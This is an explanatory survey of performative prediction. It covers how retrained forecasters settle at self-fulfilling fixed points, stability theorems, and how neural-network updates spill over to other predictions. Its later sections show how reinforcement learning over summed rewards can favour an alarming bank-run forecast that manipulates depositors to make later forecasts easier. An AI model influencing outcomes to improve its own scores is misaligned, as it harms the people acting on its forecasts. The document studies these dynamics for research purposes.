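In the simplest model of retraining, the observed frequency completely replaces the previous prediction. For the coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a developer who first announces 50% (θ = 0) sees heads 70% of the time and refits the model to θ = 0.2. Announcing 70% produces 74% heads, so the next value is 0.24, then 0.248, and the sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. Each retraining removes four fifths of the remaining distance. The loss is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. If the developer starts there, retraining moves θ away from the optimum to 0.267, then 0.253, and toward 0.25.

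When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast determines which one retraining approaches. In the example with correct forecasts at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the slope is 0.64 at the outer two and 1.18 at the middle one, so forecasts near 0.4 move away from it. A developer who starts at 0.35 gets 0.341 after one retraining and 0.331 after two, and comes within one percentage point of 0.1 after 17. A developer who starts at 0.45 comes equally close to 0.7 in the same number of steps. The expected loss is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.21 at 0.7, but retraining does not compare them. Even if the developer starts at 0, the forecast that minimises expected loss, retraining moves the forecast to 0.1.

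For the bank, the dividing line is 60%. If the newspaper first announces a 55% chance of a run, retraining lowers the forecast to 10%, and runs become rare. If it first announces 65%, retraining raises the forecast to 90%, and nine in ten banks suffer a run. The first forecast might come from records made before anyone published predictions, so a ten-point difference in those records can become an eighty-point difference in the share of banks that suffer a run.

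Treutlein and Hudson nevertheless regard such a system as safer than one that minimises its loss in use, because it reports its true beliefs and does not optimise its choice of fixed point. Correct forecasts give people better information to act on. Not optimising the choice of fixed point is less of an advantage if the starting point favours a bad outcome, as it does for the bank at 65%.

The starting point matters less if the system learns from single outcomes in large steps. In the example with three correct forecasts and a = 0.1, one outcome moves a forecast near 0.4 by four to six percentage points. Anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, the average movement toward one of those two values is at most about 0.2 points, so the forecast will cross 0.4 repeatedly and its starting point will soon stop mattering. With a = 0.001, a forecast that starts at 0.35 settles near 0.1 about 97% of the time and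 practically never leaves.

### Retraining whole models

Perdomo and colleagues extended this analysis to models with many parameters. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises the expected value of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

The definition of performative stability contains a stop-gradient because it holds the data distribution at D(θ_PS) while θ varies. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a single forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. A whole model can be stable and still predict inaccurately if no model of the same type fits its data better.

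Their main theorem gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a stable model. It uses three numbers:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. When the parameters move by one unit, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The theorem measures this by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. When the data or the parameters move by one unit, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
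- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that as the parameters change, the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance from that model by at most εβ/γ. A change of one unit in the deployed model shifts the data by at most ε, which shifts the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ.

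For the coin under squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. With ε = 0.2, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point, as in the calculation above. The theorem does not cover the example with three correct forecasts, because its slope reaches 1.18 and it has more than one stable point.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that taking one gradient step per deployment, instead of fully refitting the model, leads to the same stable model under a stricter limit on ε. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes later work by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues on two schedules for learning from single outcomes. In greedy deployment, the developer publishes the updated model after every outcome, and in lazy deployment only after multiple updates. Both converge to a stable model under similar assumptions.

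### Cycles and missing fixed points

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never converge if any one of the three conditions fails. In their simplest example, a sharper version of the Covid example, the response has a jump. The outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is one half or more, and certain to be 1 if it is less. No forecast is stable, and complete retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Each of these forecasts has the largest possible loss, 1, while a constant forecast of one half would have a loss of 0.25.

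Smaller steps make this failure much milder. With a = 0.1, the forecast ends up alternating between about 47% and 53%, and the loss is about 0.28. No correct forecast exists, but this one stays close to the performative optimum of one half.

In a second example, the response is smooth and a stable point exists, but retraining usually does not converge to it. The parameter θ can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best fit is always at one end of the range. However small ε is, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 unless it starts at the stable point, 0. In ordinary supervised learning, a loss without strong convexity usually just takes longer to minimise, but here it can prevent convergence. Adding a penalty on large parameters restores the curvature, and Perdomo and colleagues use such a penalty to reach a stable point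 whose performative risk is close to the lowest.

Jumps are common where people act on a cut-off, as when a school offers help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level. The original theorem's guarantee does not apply to those uses.

### Settling at the highest loss

Miller and colleagues found that retraining can settle on the model with the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β. They also proved that the gap between this model's risk and the lowest risk can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a specially built loss, but a version of the coin example shows the same thing under squared error.

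If a coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0) but follows the forecast strongly (ε = 0.8), a forecast of 100% heads makes it land heads 90% of the time, with an expected loss of 0.10. Retraining on those tosses gives a forecast of 90%, which produces heads 82% of the time and a loss of 0.154. The next forecast is 82%, with a loss of 0.189. Each retraining improves the fit to the latest data but raises the loss once the new forecast is announced, until the forecasts converge to 50%, where the loss is 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce.

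The following table compares the averaging update's destination with the loss minimiser's for each of the worked examples.

| Example | Update settles at | Loss there | Loss is lowest at | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 | 75% | 0.188 | 83.3% | 0.183 |
| Three correct forecasts, start below 40% | 10% | 0.090 | 0% | 0.056 |
| Three correct forecasts, start above 40% | 70% | 0.210 | 0% | 0.056 |
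| Disruptive election forecast | 77.7% | 0.173 | about 70% | 0.156 |
| Unbiased coin, ε = 0.8 | 50% | 0.250 | 0% or 100% | 0.100 |

Every forecast in the second column is correct, and none in the fourth is. The loss at 50% is the worst possible, even for an honest forecast, because an unbiased coin is impossible to predict. Someone who wants accurate forecasts and doesn't care how predictable the coin is would prefer that result to an announcement of 100%.

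Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For the first coin, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083. For the unbiased coin, the bound is 1.6, which is larger than the whole range of possible forecasts. Miller and colleagues point out that the bound is often too loose to be informative.

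### Neural networks, partial responses and several learners

A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so the original theorem doesn't apply. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) restates the conditions in terms of predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it isn't in the network's parameters, and people usually react to predictions and not to parameters. Retraining then converges to a stable classifier if changes in the predictions have a small enough effect on the data. If the network can only approximate the best predictions, retraining converges to a neighbourhood of the stable classifier, and the neighbourhood shrinks as the approximation improves.

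This result needs a stricter measure of how far the data move. Mofakhami and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, which is finite only if the old and new data cover the same range of cases. They also construct an example in which retraining alternates between two models forever, however weak the data's response is when measured by the earth mover's distance instead.

The theory was tested on a credit-scoring dataset with a small two-layer network. In the simulation, rejected loan applicants reapply after changing the features that are easy to manipulate, such as the number of open credit lines. The data depend less on the model when a setting, δ, is larger. The theory guarantees convergence to a neighbourhood for networks when δ is above about 0.67, and the simulations at 0.7 and 0.9 converged as expected. The simulated applicants follow a rule that satisfies the theorem's assumptions,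 so the experiment supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real applicants behave.

In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), only part of the data responds to the model, which loosens the condition on ε. If half the data never responds, the limit on the other half's sensitivity doubles. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) finds that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can converge faster than any method in a broad class that uses only the latest data.

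Interaction between learners can remove a guarantee of stability that each would have alone. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) considers several systems that retrain on data they all influence, and collects the strengths of these influences in a matrix. If the matrix's largest growth factor (its spectral radius) is below 1, repeated retraining reaches a unique stable equilibrium from any starting point. Suppose two banks each have an influence of 0.5 on their own next model and 0.4 on the other's. The growth factor is 0.9, so the guarantee holds. If the cross-influence rises to 0.6, the factor becomes 1.1 and the guarantee no longer applies, although each bank alone would have a factor of only 0.5.

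### An update or a search

Demski has argued that the common picture of gradient descent as a search misdescribes online learning, in which a system trains on outcomes as they arrive. In a search, the learner walks downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. The landscape is fixed, so a small enough step lowers the loss on average, and steps that are too small only slow the learner down. In online learning, a step is a bet that the future will resemble recent data, and it may not lower the loss even on average. The step size determines how much the system learns from each observation. Demski therefore prefers to think of a step as an update, like a Bayesian's revision of probabilities given new evidence.

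In the unbiased coin example, every retraining raises the loss in use, so the updates are not descending that loss. With a single forecast p, the average update does move down a curve whose slope is p − f(p), where f(p) is the average outcome when the forecast is p. Such a curve always exists, but its height is not the loss.

With two forecasts that influence each other, even this can fail. In a made-up example, an imitator wears a tie with the probability forecast for a trendsetter, and the trendsetter wears one with a probability of 1 minus the forecast for the imitator. The only correct forecasts are 50% for both. Repeated complete retraining takes the forecasts from 100% for the imitator and 50% for the trendsetter to 50% and 0%, then 0% and 50%, then 50% and 100%, then back to the start. With small steps, the forecasts spiral in toward 50%. These steps can't be the downhill directions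 of any landscape, because a loop around the centre in the direction of the spiral would go downhill all the way yet end at the height where it began.

Updates toward observed outcomes can converge, alternate or cycle, and Demski thought most learning algorithms don't guarantee a fixed point. This weakens the claim that a trained predictor must be minimising something about the world.

### Low regret means accurate forecasts

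Regret, a measure of success in online learning, is the system's total loss minus the total loss that an alternative would have had on the same outcomes. Those outcomes include the ones that the system's own forecasts brought about, and regret doesn't account for how they might have differed if the alternative's forecasts had been published instead.

Treutlein and Hudson compare the system with experts who know the true probability of each event but not whether it will happen. The best expert announces f(p), so under squared error its expected loss is only the event's uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)). The system's regret per forecast is the rest of its own expected loss,

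(p − f(p))²,

which is the squared error of the announced probability. A system has "no regret" if its average regret falls to zero over time. Treutlein and Hudson prove for strictly proper scoring rules, under some continuity and boundedness conditions, that this happens exactly when the average prediction error also falls to zero. The forecasts don't have to converge and may keep moving between fixed points. If they do converge, the limit is a fixed point.

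The performative optimum fails by this measure. For the first coin, announcing 83.3% has a regret of 0.0044 on every toss, while announcing 75% has none. In the example with three correct forecasts, a system that stays at 0.7 has no regret even though its loss is 0.21, and one that announces 0 has a regret of about 0.003 each time even though its loss is only 0.056.

The result depends on this definition of regret. Treutlein and Hudson note that Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) compare each forecast's loss with the loss an alternative would have had if people had responded to that alternative. Under that definition, only systems that approach the performative optimum have no regret. So a developer who reads that an algorithm is "no-regret" has to check which comparison its designers used before concluding anything about manipulation.

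### Stability by mixing models

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) used regret to remove the restrictions on how people respond. They consider a mixture, in which the developer picks a model at random from a set each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that if a developer runs any no-regret algorithm and mixes all the models it produced with equal weight, the mixture becomes stable as the average regret falls to zero. The proof holds however strongly the model influences people, even if their response to it changes in jumps.

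The algorithm's regret compares its losses with those of the best single model on the same data, and the definition of a stable mixture uses the same comparison. Gradient descent has no regret under standard conditions. Refitting to all the data collected so far also has no regret for losses such as squared error.

In the example where complete retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0, refitting to all past outcomes brings the forecast close to one half, where it moves back and forth across the cut-off like the alternating forecaster in the Covid example. Each forecast is still wrong, but the mixture is nearly stable because no constant forecast would have done noticeably better on the resulting outcomes. Stability of a mixture is a much weaker property than a correct public forecast, and it does not imply anything about the newest model on its own, which is the one most developers deploy.

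Finding a single stable model can be far harder. Farina and Perdomo report a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that the task is PPAD-hard in general once the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, even if the loss and the response are smooth. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding the equilibria of games, and computer scientists know of no efficient method for the hardest problems in it.

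The remaining constraint is the number of models the developer has to deploy. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, they give a method that finds a stable mixture in roughly d log(1/τ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted shortfall from exact stability. In earlier methods, the number of deployments grows as a power of 1/τ. They also show that averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model when εβ/γ is at most 1. The original retraining theorem does not cover the case where it equals 1.

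For a scoring formula with 20 parameters and τ = 0.001, d log(1/τ) is about 140 deployments, ignoring constants, so a platform that deploys 36 models a year would need around four years. A neural network with billions of parameters would need far more deployments than any schedule allows, and its loss isn't convex in the parameters anyway.

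## How one update changes a neural network's other predictions

The averaging update for a single forecast changes only that forecast. In a neural network, the same parameters produce every prediction, so a step that corrects the forecast for one bank also changes the forecasts for others. If the step moved only the forecasts for very similar banks, and always toward the observed outcome, the network would be a local averager, and the results for a single forecast would apply almost unchanged. Networks come close to this in some experiments but not in others.

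### A formula for the spillover

Let p(x) be the network's prediction in case x, and let g(x) be its gradient, which lists how fast p(x) rises as each parameter rises. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − p(x))², where the ½ cancels the factor of 2 from differentiation, then a training step on x with learning rate η adds η(y − p(x)) times g(x) to the parameters.

Those changes also move the prediction for another case, x′, at the rates listed in g(x′). Multiplying each change by its rate and adding up the results gives, to first order,

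change in p(x′) = η × (y − p(x)) × K(x′, x).

K(x′, x) is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. It is large when changing the same parameters moves both predictions in the same direction. Researchers call K the neural tangent kernel and use it to measure how similar two cases are for that network.

Suppose the network gives bank x a 0.30 chance of a run, the run happens, and η is 0.1. If K(x, x) = 1, the forecast for x rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07, to 0.37. If K(x′, x) = 0.6, the forecast for bank x′ rises by 0.042, although nothing has happened at x′.

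For x itself, the formula is the averaging update with a = ηK(x, x). K(x, x) is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so a small enough step on x alone never moves the prediction for x away from the outcome. The prediction for x′ has no such guarantee. The formula doesn't contain p(x′), so that prediction rises by 0.042 whether it was 0.30 or 0.98, and from 0.98 it ends up above 1.

K(x′, x) can also be negative. *Unified dynamics of training, learning, inference, and reinforcement in neural networks* (2026) gives a small example with two parameters, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, and three predictions, a + b, a and 1 − b. A step that moves the first prediction toward a target of 1.3, at a learning rate of 0.2, raises both parameters by 0.2. The first prediction, whose similarity to itself is 2, rises by 0.4. The second, whose similarity to the first is 1, rises by 0.2, and the third, whose similarity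 to the first is −1, falls by 0.2.

The formula is exact there because the predictions are simple sums. If a fourth prediction were the product ab, the same step would raise it from 0.02 to 0.12, and the first-order formula would account for only 0.06 of that increase. With a step one tenth the size, the formula would miss about 6% of the change.

A network that outputs log-odds can't predict a probability above 1. For such a network, the formula gives the change in log-odds, and the same change moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. With the numbers above, a forecast of 0.50 for x′ rises by about 0.01, and a forecast of 0.98 by less than 0.001. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the formula to any number of classes by splitting it into three factors: the gap between prediction and label at x, the similarity K, and a normalising factor at x′.

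### Local averages follow stricter rules

A nearest-neighbour method predicts the average outcome of the few recorded cases most similar to the new one. Kernel smoothing uses more of the records but gives closer cases more weight. In both methods the weights are never negative and sum to one, so a prediction always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes. A newly recorded bank run can raise the predicted chance of a run in other cases or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it.

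Suppose a smoother has records of two banks similar to bank x′. The first had a run and has similarity 0.6 to x′, and the second had no run and has similarity 0.2. The smoother divides each similarity by their sum, 0.8, so it predicts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for x′. If both banks had had runs, it would predict 1.

Gradient steps don't include that division. If repeated steps raise the forecast for x from 0.30 to 1 and K stays constant, the forecast for x′ rises by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. It reaches 0.72 if it started at 0.30, and 1.22 if it started at 0.80. The network's forecast therefore depends on its starting value as well as on the data. If the similarity is negative, a run at one bank lowers the forecast for another.

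Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved a theorem that seems to bring networks closer to these methods. A kernel machine predicts by summing over training cases, each weighted partly by its similarity to the new case. Domingos added up the formula for a single step over the whole of training. As the learning rate shrinks toward zero, the final prediction for x becomes

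starting prediction + sum over training cases i of aᵢ × Kpath(x, xᵢ).

Kpath is the similarity K accumulated along the path the parameters took during training. Under half squared error, aᵢ is the average error on case i during training, weighted toward the moments when that case was most similar to x.

The theorem applies to any architecture, but it doesn't imply that a network's prediction is an average over nearby training examples. The numbers aᵢ can be negative and needn't sum to one, and the starting prediction stays in the formula. Domingos also notes that the aᵢ depend on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine uses the same ones for every new case. The path kernel also needn't shrink as inputs get farther apart. In one of his examples, all the peaks of a sine wave are close in gradient space, however far apart they are. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), a discussion of the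 theorem, explains that with a Gaussian kernel, which falls off with distance, the closest samples are responsible for the model's response. Only measurements can show whether a particular network's path kernel also falls off with distance.

Domingos concluded that deep learning stores examples and matches new cases to them, and he doubted that it discovers new representations of the data. The theorem doesn't go that far. The training path depends on the data, so Kpath already includes any similarities the network has learned.

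### Experiments on nearby and distant cases

In *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, He and Su (2019) call a classifier locally elastic if an update on an input x changes its prediction for another input x′ a lot when the two are similar and only a little when they are not. They measure this by dividing the size of the change in the prediction at x′ by the size of the change at x.

The first experiments used two artificial datasets whose points lie on known shapes, so that distances could be measured along the shape. In two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the correlations between distance and relative change were −0.97 and −0.92 on the two datasets. In linear networks of the same size, they were −0.48 and −0.14.

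In a linear model, a training step on one case can change the predictions for distant cases the most. With a single input and a constant term, a step on a case at 1 moves the prediction at 10 by 5.5 times as much as the prediction at 1. He and Su show that in a two-layer ReLU network with random starting parameters, this ratio is multiplied by the fraction of units active on the first case that are also active on the second. Dissimilar cases have fewer active units in common, so a step on one has less effect on the other.

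He and Su then tested whether they could use K to recover categories missing from the labels. They gave a network 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 8, all with the same label, and 1,000 images of other digits with the opposite label. After each update on a 5 or an 8, they recorded how the predictions for all the 5s and 8s changed, and used these changes to sort the images into two groups. If updates are local, the 5s should be in one group and the 8s in the other. The table shows the percentage of images sorted correctly when they estimated K from these changes. Guessing would give about 50%.

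| Digits | Sorting by pixels (K-means) | Two-layer network | Convolutional network | Small ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 8 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 64.1 | 50.2 |
| 4 and 9 | 54.5 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 60.4 |
| 7 and 9 | 55.5 | 64.6 | 91.3 | 54.8 |
| 5 and 9 | 56.3 | 67.8 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
| 3 and 5 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 66.9 |
| 3 and 8 | 76.5 | 78.8 | 87.4 | 68.8 |

The convolutional network, a type designed for images, did best on most pairs. He and Su had chosen the pairs that were hardest to sort by pixels, which makes the other results look better in comparison with the first column. They concluded that their small ResNet, a network with shortcuts between layers, didn't seem to capture local elasticity. Results were much weaker on small colour photographs, where the best result across six pairs and four versions of the method was 63.0%, for cars and birds, and no other exceeded 60%. The evidence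 for locality is strong for simple shapes, uneven for digits and slight for photographs.

In Ren's experiments with digits, visual similarity only partly predicted which of the network's predictions moved together. A training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which has a similar shape, but had almost no effect on the prediction for an image of a 0, which does not. However, Ren also found clear pairings between digits that look little alike, such as 6 and 7, or 2 and 5.

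Predictions most resembled local averages on examples with misleading labels. Ren generated data in three classes with known true probabilities and trained a small network on the labels. The prediction for a misleadingly labelled example first moved toward the true probabilities, because similar examples mostly had correct labels, and later turned toward the example's own wrong label. Most predictions were close to the true probabilities partway through training, but by the end the network had nearly memorised the labels.

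The network therefore behaved as if it were averaging nearby examples early in training, and less so later. If bank forecasts follow the same pattern, brief training would produce forecasts close to the frequency of runs among similar banks, while long training on a fixed set of records would push the forecast for each recorded bank toward 0 or 1.

### Similarities that change during training

If K stayed constant, a developer could calculate in advance which forecasts would move together. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), K stays nearly constant when the network is sufficiently wide, its starting parameters are suitable and the learning rates are small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a fixed-feature theory, because training changes how much weight the network gives to its features but hardly changes the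 features themselves. Outside those conditions, the features change substantially.

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that the fixed-kernel picture "cannot be the crux of deep learning" because, in it, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how the network learns. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly defends the theory by proposing a definition of features under which they evolve even when the kernel is fixed. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds that in one simplified model, the kernel K either stays constant in the limit or changes on the same timescale as the loss, depending on how the model's terms scale with its size.

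Some of the locality that He and Su measured seems to come from training. Their sorting method worked better when they started from trained parameters than from random ones. *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) reports that models with a fixed kernel are more locally elastic than linear models but far less so than trained networks. It also reports that adding label information to the kernel makes it significantly more local.

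K may still be stable enough to be useful. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) mentions earlier work that found two phases of learning, with K changing in the first and barely changing in the second. In Ren's digit experiment, the size of K kept changing after the first 30 passes through the data, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable. If that pattern holds, a developer who measured K once could say roughly which forecasts would move together, but not by how much.

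### Spillovers in language models

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, applied the formula to finetuning, which means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples. They trained models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the probability of several kinds of answer for 500 of those prompts. The models had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Ren's thesis describes the experiments in detail.

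The probability of the answer used in training rose steadily, while the probability of its rephrasings rose at first and then fell. Ren explains that rephrasings become more likely because they are similar to the trained answer, but probabilities have to sum to one, so the trained answer's growing share eventually makes them less likely. Ungrammatical answers, which are less similar, became less likely throughout. These results are consistent with fairly local learning.

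But the preferred answer to one training question also became more probable as an answer to a different one, and its probability kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than the correct answer's. Ren attributes this to training on both questions, each of which pushes the probability up. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why finetuned models sometimes use facts from one context to answer a question in another. The experiments are better evidence for the spillover than for this explanation of real errors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the same formula to study over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones.

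Training on one case can also improve a network's performance on distant cases. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), reinforcement learning on a single maths problem raised a Qwen model's success rate on test problems by up to 50 percentage points. A local averager with one recorded problem could only repeat that problem's answer on distant ones. A plausible explanation is that training changed how the model works through problems in general.

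### Banks with no published forecast

In these experiments, the predictions didn't influence the outcomes. If a published forecast does cause an outcome, the formula implies that updating on that outcome also shifts the network's forecasts for similar cases where no forecast was published. The experiments didn't test this inference.

Suppose the newspaper publishes a 65% chance of a run at bank x and, as in the earlier bank example, repeated updates raise the forecast by 25 points, to 90%. The newspaper doesn't publish the same network's forecast for bank x′, which starts at 55%. If K(x′, x) stays at 0.6 times K(x, x), and the network never trains on outcomes at x′, its forecast there rises by 15 points, to 70%. Depositors at x′ haven't seen a forecast for their bank, so unless the trouble at x frightens them, the chance of a run there hasn't changed. If 55% was right before, the forecast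 is now 15 points too high.

The mistaken forecast could later become self-fulfilling. If the newspaper begins to publish forecasts for x′ and depositors there respond in the same way, retraining raises a starting forecast of 70% to 90%, because 70% is above the 60% dividing line. A starting forecast of 55% would have fallen to 10%. This can happen without the network trying to influence anyone, since each update only follows the observed outcome.

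If the network also trains on outcomes at x′, those outcomes pull its forecast for x′ back. As long as the network can tell the two banks apart, training can settle only when each forecast matches its own bank's outcomes on average, so the spillover is temporary. If the network's inputs don't distinguish the banks, it must give both the same forecast. With equal amounts of data from each, that forecast can settle only where it equals the average of the two banks' probabilities of a run, which is generally wrong for both.

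## If the system is rewarded for accuracy over time

An averaging update uses the outcome itself. If a run happens after a forecast of 0.3, the software can calculate that a higher forecast would have had a lower loss. In reinforcement learning, the software receives only a score for the system's output and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score doesn't show whether a forecast did well by describing the event or by changing it, so this training can reward both.

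Xu et al. (2026) also note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that supervised fine-tuning improves forecasts against labelled targets, while reinforcement learning improves the expected reward of everything a system does to reach a forecast, and so may also change its intermediate actions. If the developer adds up the scores from a series of forecasts, an early forecast can earn credit for making later ones easier.

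### A score instead of an answer

Sometimes the only feedback is a score. In an example from *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), someone routes a message to one unit and learns whether that unit was right, but not which other unit would have been right.

A policy gradient can learn from such feedback. The system picks its output at random, with probabilities that depend on its parameters. If it picks forecast p and receives a score R, training changes the parameters by

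η × (R − b) × gradient of log π(p),

where π(p) is the probability of picking p, η is the learning rate and b is a baseline, often the average score. A forecast that scores above the baseline becomes more likely, and one that scores below it becomes less likely.

In the example with correct forecasts at 10%, 40% and 70%, suppose the system announces 10% half the time and 70% the other half. If its score is minus the squared error, its average score is −0.15, which is the baseline.

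| Announced | Outcome | Chance of this outcome | Score | Score minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Event | 10% | −0.81 | −0.66 |
| 10% | No event | 90% | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| 70% | Event | 70% | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| 70% | No event | 30% | −0.49 | −0.34 |

Both forecasts are correct once announced, but over many outcomes 10% scores 0.06 above the baseline on average and 70% scores 0.06 below it. Policy gradient training therefore shifts the system toward 10%, the forecast that makes the event easier to predict, whereas an averaging update that starts at 70% stays there. If the system could also announce 0, training would shift it to that forecast instead, which is false but has the lowest loss of all, making it the performative optimum.

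A policy gradient therefore also follows the part of the slope that comes from people's response to the forecast, which an averaging update leaves out. Unlike PerfGD, it needs no separate estimate of that response, because its scores come from outcomes that the forecasts helped to cause. Treutlein and Hudson note that a system would also take this response into account if it tried forecasts at random, learned the average score of each, and announced the one with the highest average.

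A policy gradient can still miss the optimum. In this example, a system that only tries forecasts close to its current one can get stuck near 80%, as can happen with any search by small steps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that finding the best model in such cases requires wider exploration, and they describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that makes exploration more efficient. After each deployment, the developer can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same data, and is then uncertain only about how the data would have changed if people had been using that model.

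### Reinforcement learning that ignores influence

Some reinforcement learning methods produce averaging updates. *Narrow Decision Models* describes one in which the model assigns a probability to each possible answer and the software draws one answer at random according to those probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the drawn answer's probability if that answer is right, and the negative of its probability if it is wrong. On average, the update step is exactly half the step that squared error would give.

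If a newspaper published the whole list of probabilities, people's reactions would depend on the list, not on which answer the software drew afterwards. Training therefore couldn't reward a draw for influencing people, and the forecasts could settle only at a fixed point. Laya, an open model mentioned in the same work, is trained by adding random noise to each forecast and scoring the noisy version. If people saw the noisy forecasts, the scores would reflect their reactions, and training would move toward the performative optimum.

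Which forecasts the training favours also depends on the baseline their scores are compared with. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that recurs in work on language-model forecasters, samples several answers to one question and compares each score with the group's average. For the biased coin, suppose one sampled forecast is 83.3%, the others are all 75%, and the newspaper publishes the 83.3%. Heads then comes up 76.7% of the time. On those tosses, the published forecast has an expected loss of 0.183 and the unpublished ones have 0.179, so GRPO makes 83.3% less likely. If the software instead compared the published forecast with the 0.1875 that 75% earns when the newspaper publishes it, 83.3% would have the lower loss. Publishing 83.3% makes the coin more predictable for every forecast in the group, so most of that benefit cancels out when GRPO compares each score with the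 group's average.

Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval, a method designed to avoid rewarding a system for its influence. The software samples the action the system takes separately from the action a supervisor judges. The action taken can still affect the supervisor's judgement, but it gets no credit for that effect.

Retraining in rounds has a similar effect. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for environments that respond to a policy all solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in the environment the previous policy produced, deploy the result and repeat. They are designed to reach a performatively stable policy, which can be worse than the optimal one. So a bank forecaster trained in a simulator of last year's depositors is unlikely to learn how this year's depositors will react to its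 forecasts, unless the simulator includes that reaction.

### Adding up the scores

The methods above give each forecast credit only for its own score. Suppose the newspaper's system can make an accurate forecast in March, with an expected loss of 0.16, or an alarming one, with an expected loss of 0.21. Its expected loss in June will be 0.24 after the accurate forecast but only 0.09 after the alarming one, which leads depositors to move to safer banks. The accurate forecast is better if only March counts, but over both months its expected loss is 0.40, compared with 0.30 for the alarming one.

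Most reinforcement learning systems maximise a sum of this kind, but multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. In this example, the alarming forecast earns a higher total reward if γ is above one third.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how one common method, Q-learning, passes the credit back. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves that estimate in the direction of

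R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the alarming March forecast approaches −0.21 − 0.9 × 0.09 = −0.291, and the estimate for the accurate one approaches −0.376. In a longer chain, credit moves back one step at a time, so a forecast can gain from an improvement many steps later.

The system doesn't have to represent how the March forecast led to the easier question. In Monte Carlo control, another method that Butlin describes, the system averages the total reward that followed each choice and favours the choices with the highest averages. A newspaper could train a system this way without the system or anyone involved having a theory of how depositors behave.

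### Why supervised training gives little credit for later effects

A supervised learner in the same position receives a correction for March in March and a correction for June in June. The June correction strengthens the parts of the network that answered well, without specially favouring those that made June easy to forecast. Demski's argument in *Partial Agency* also takes the earlier loss into account. In March, the parts that favour the alarming forecast raise the loss by 0.05, so the March update weakens them.

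Other parts of the network may be able to give the same good answers in June without having favoured alarm in March. Demski compares them to parasites because they share the June credit that the manipulation makes possible but avoid the March penalty. They therefore grow at the expense of the manipulative parts, which may earn too little credit to survive, and eventually the manipulation stops.

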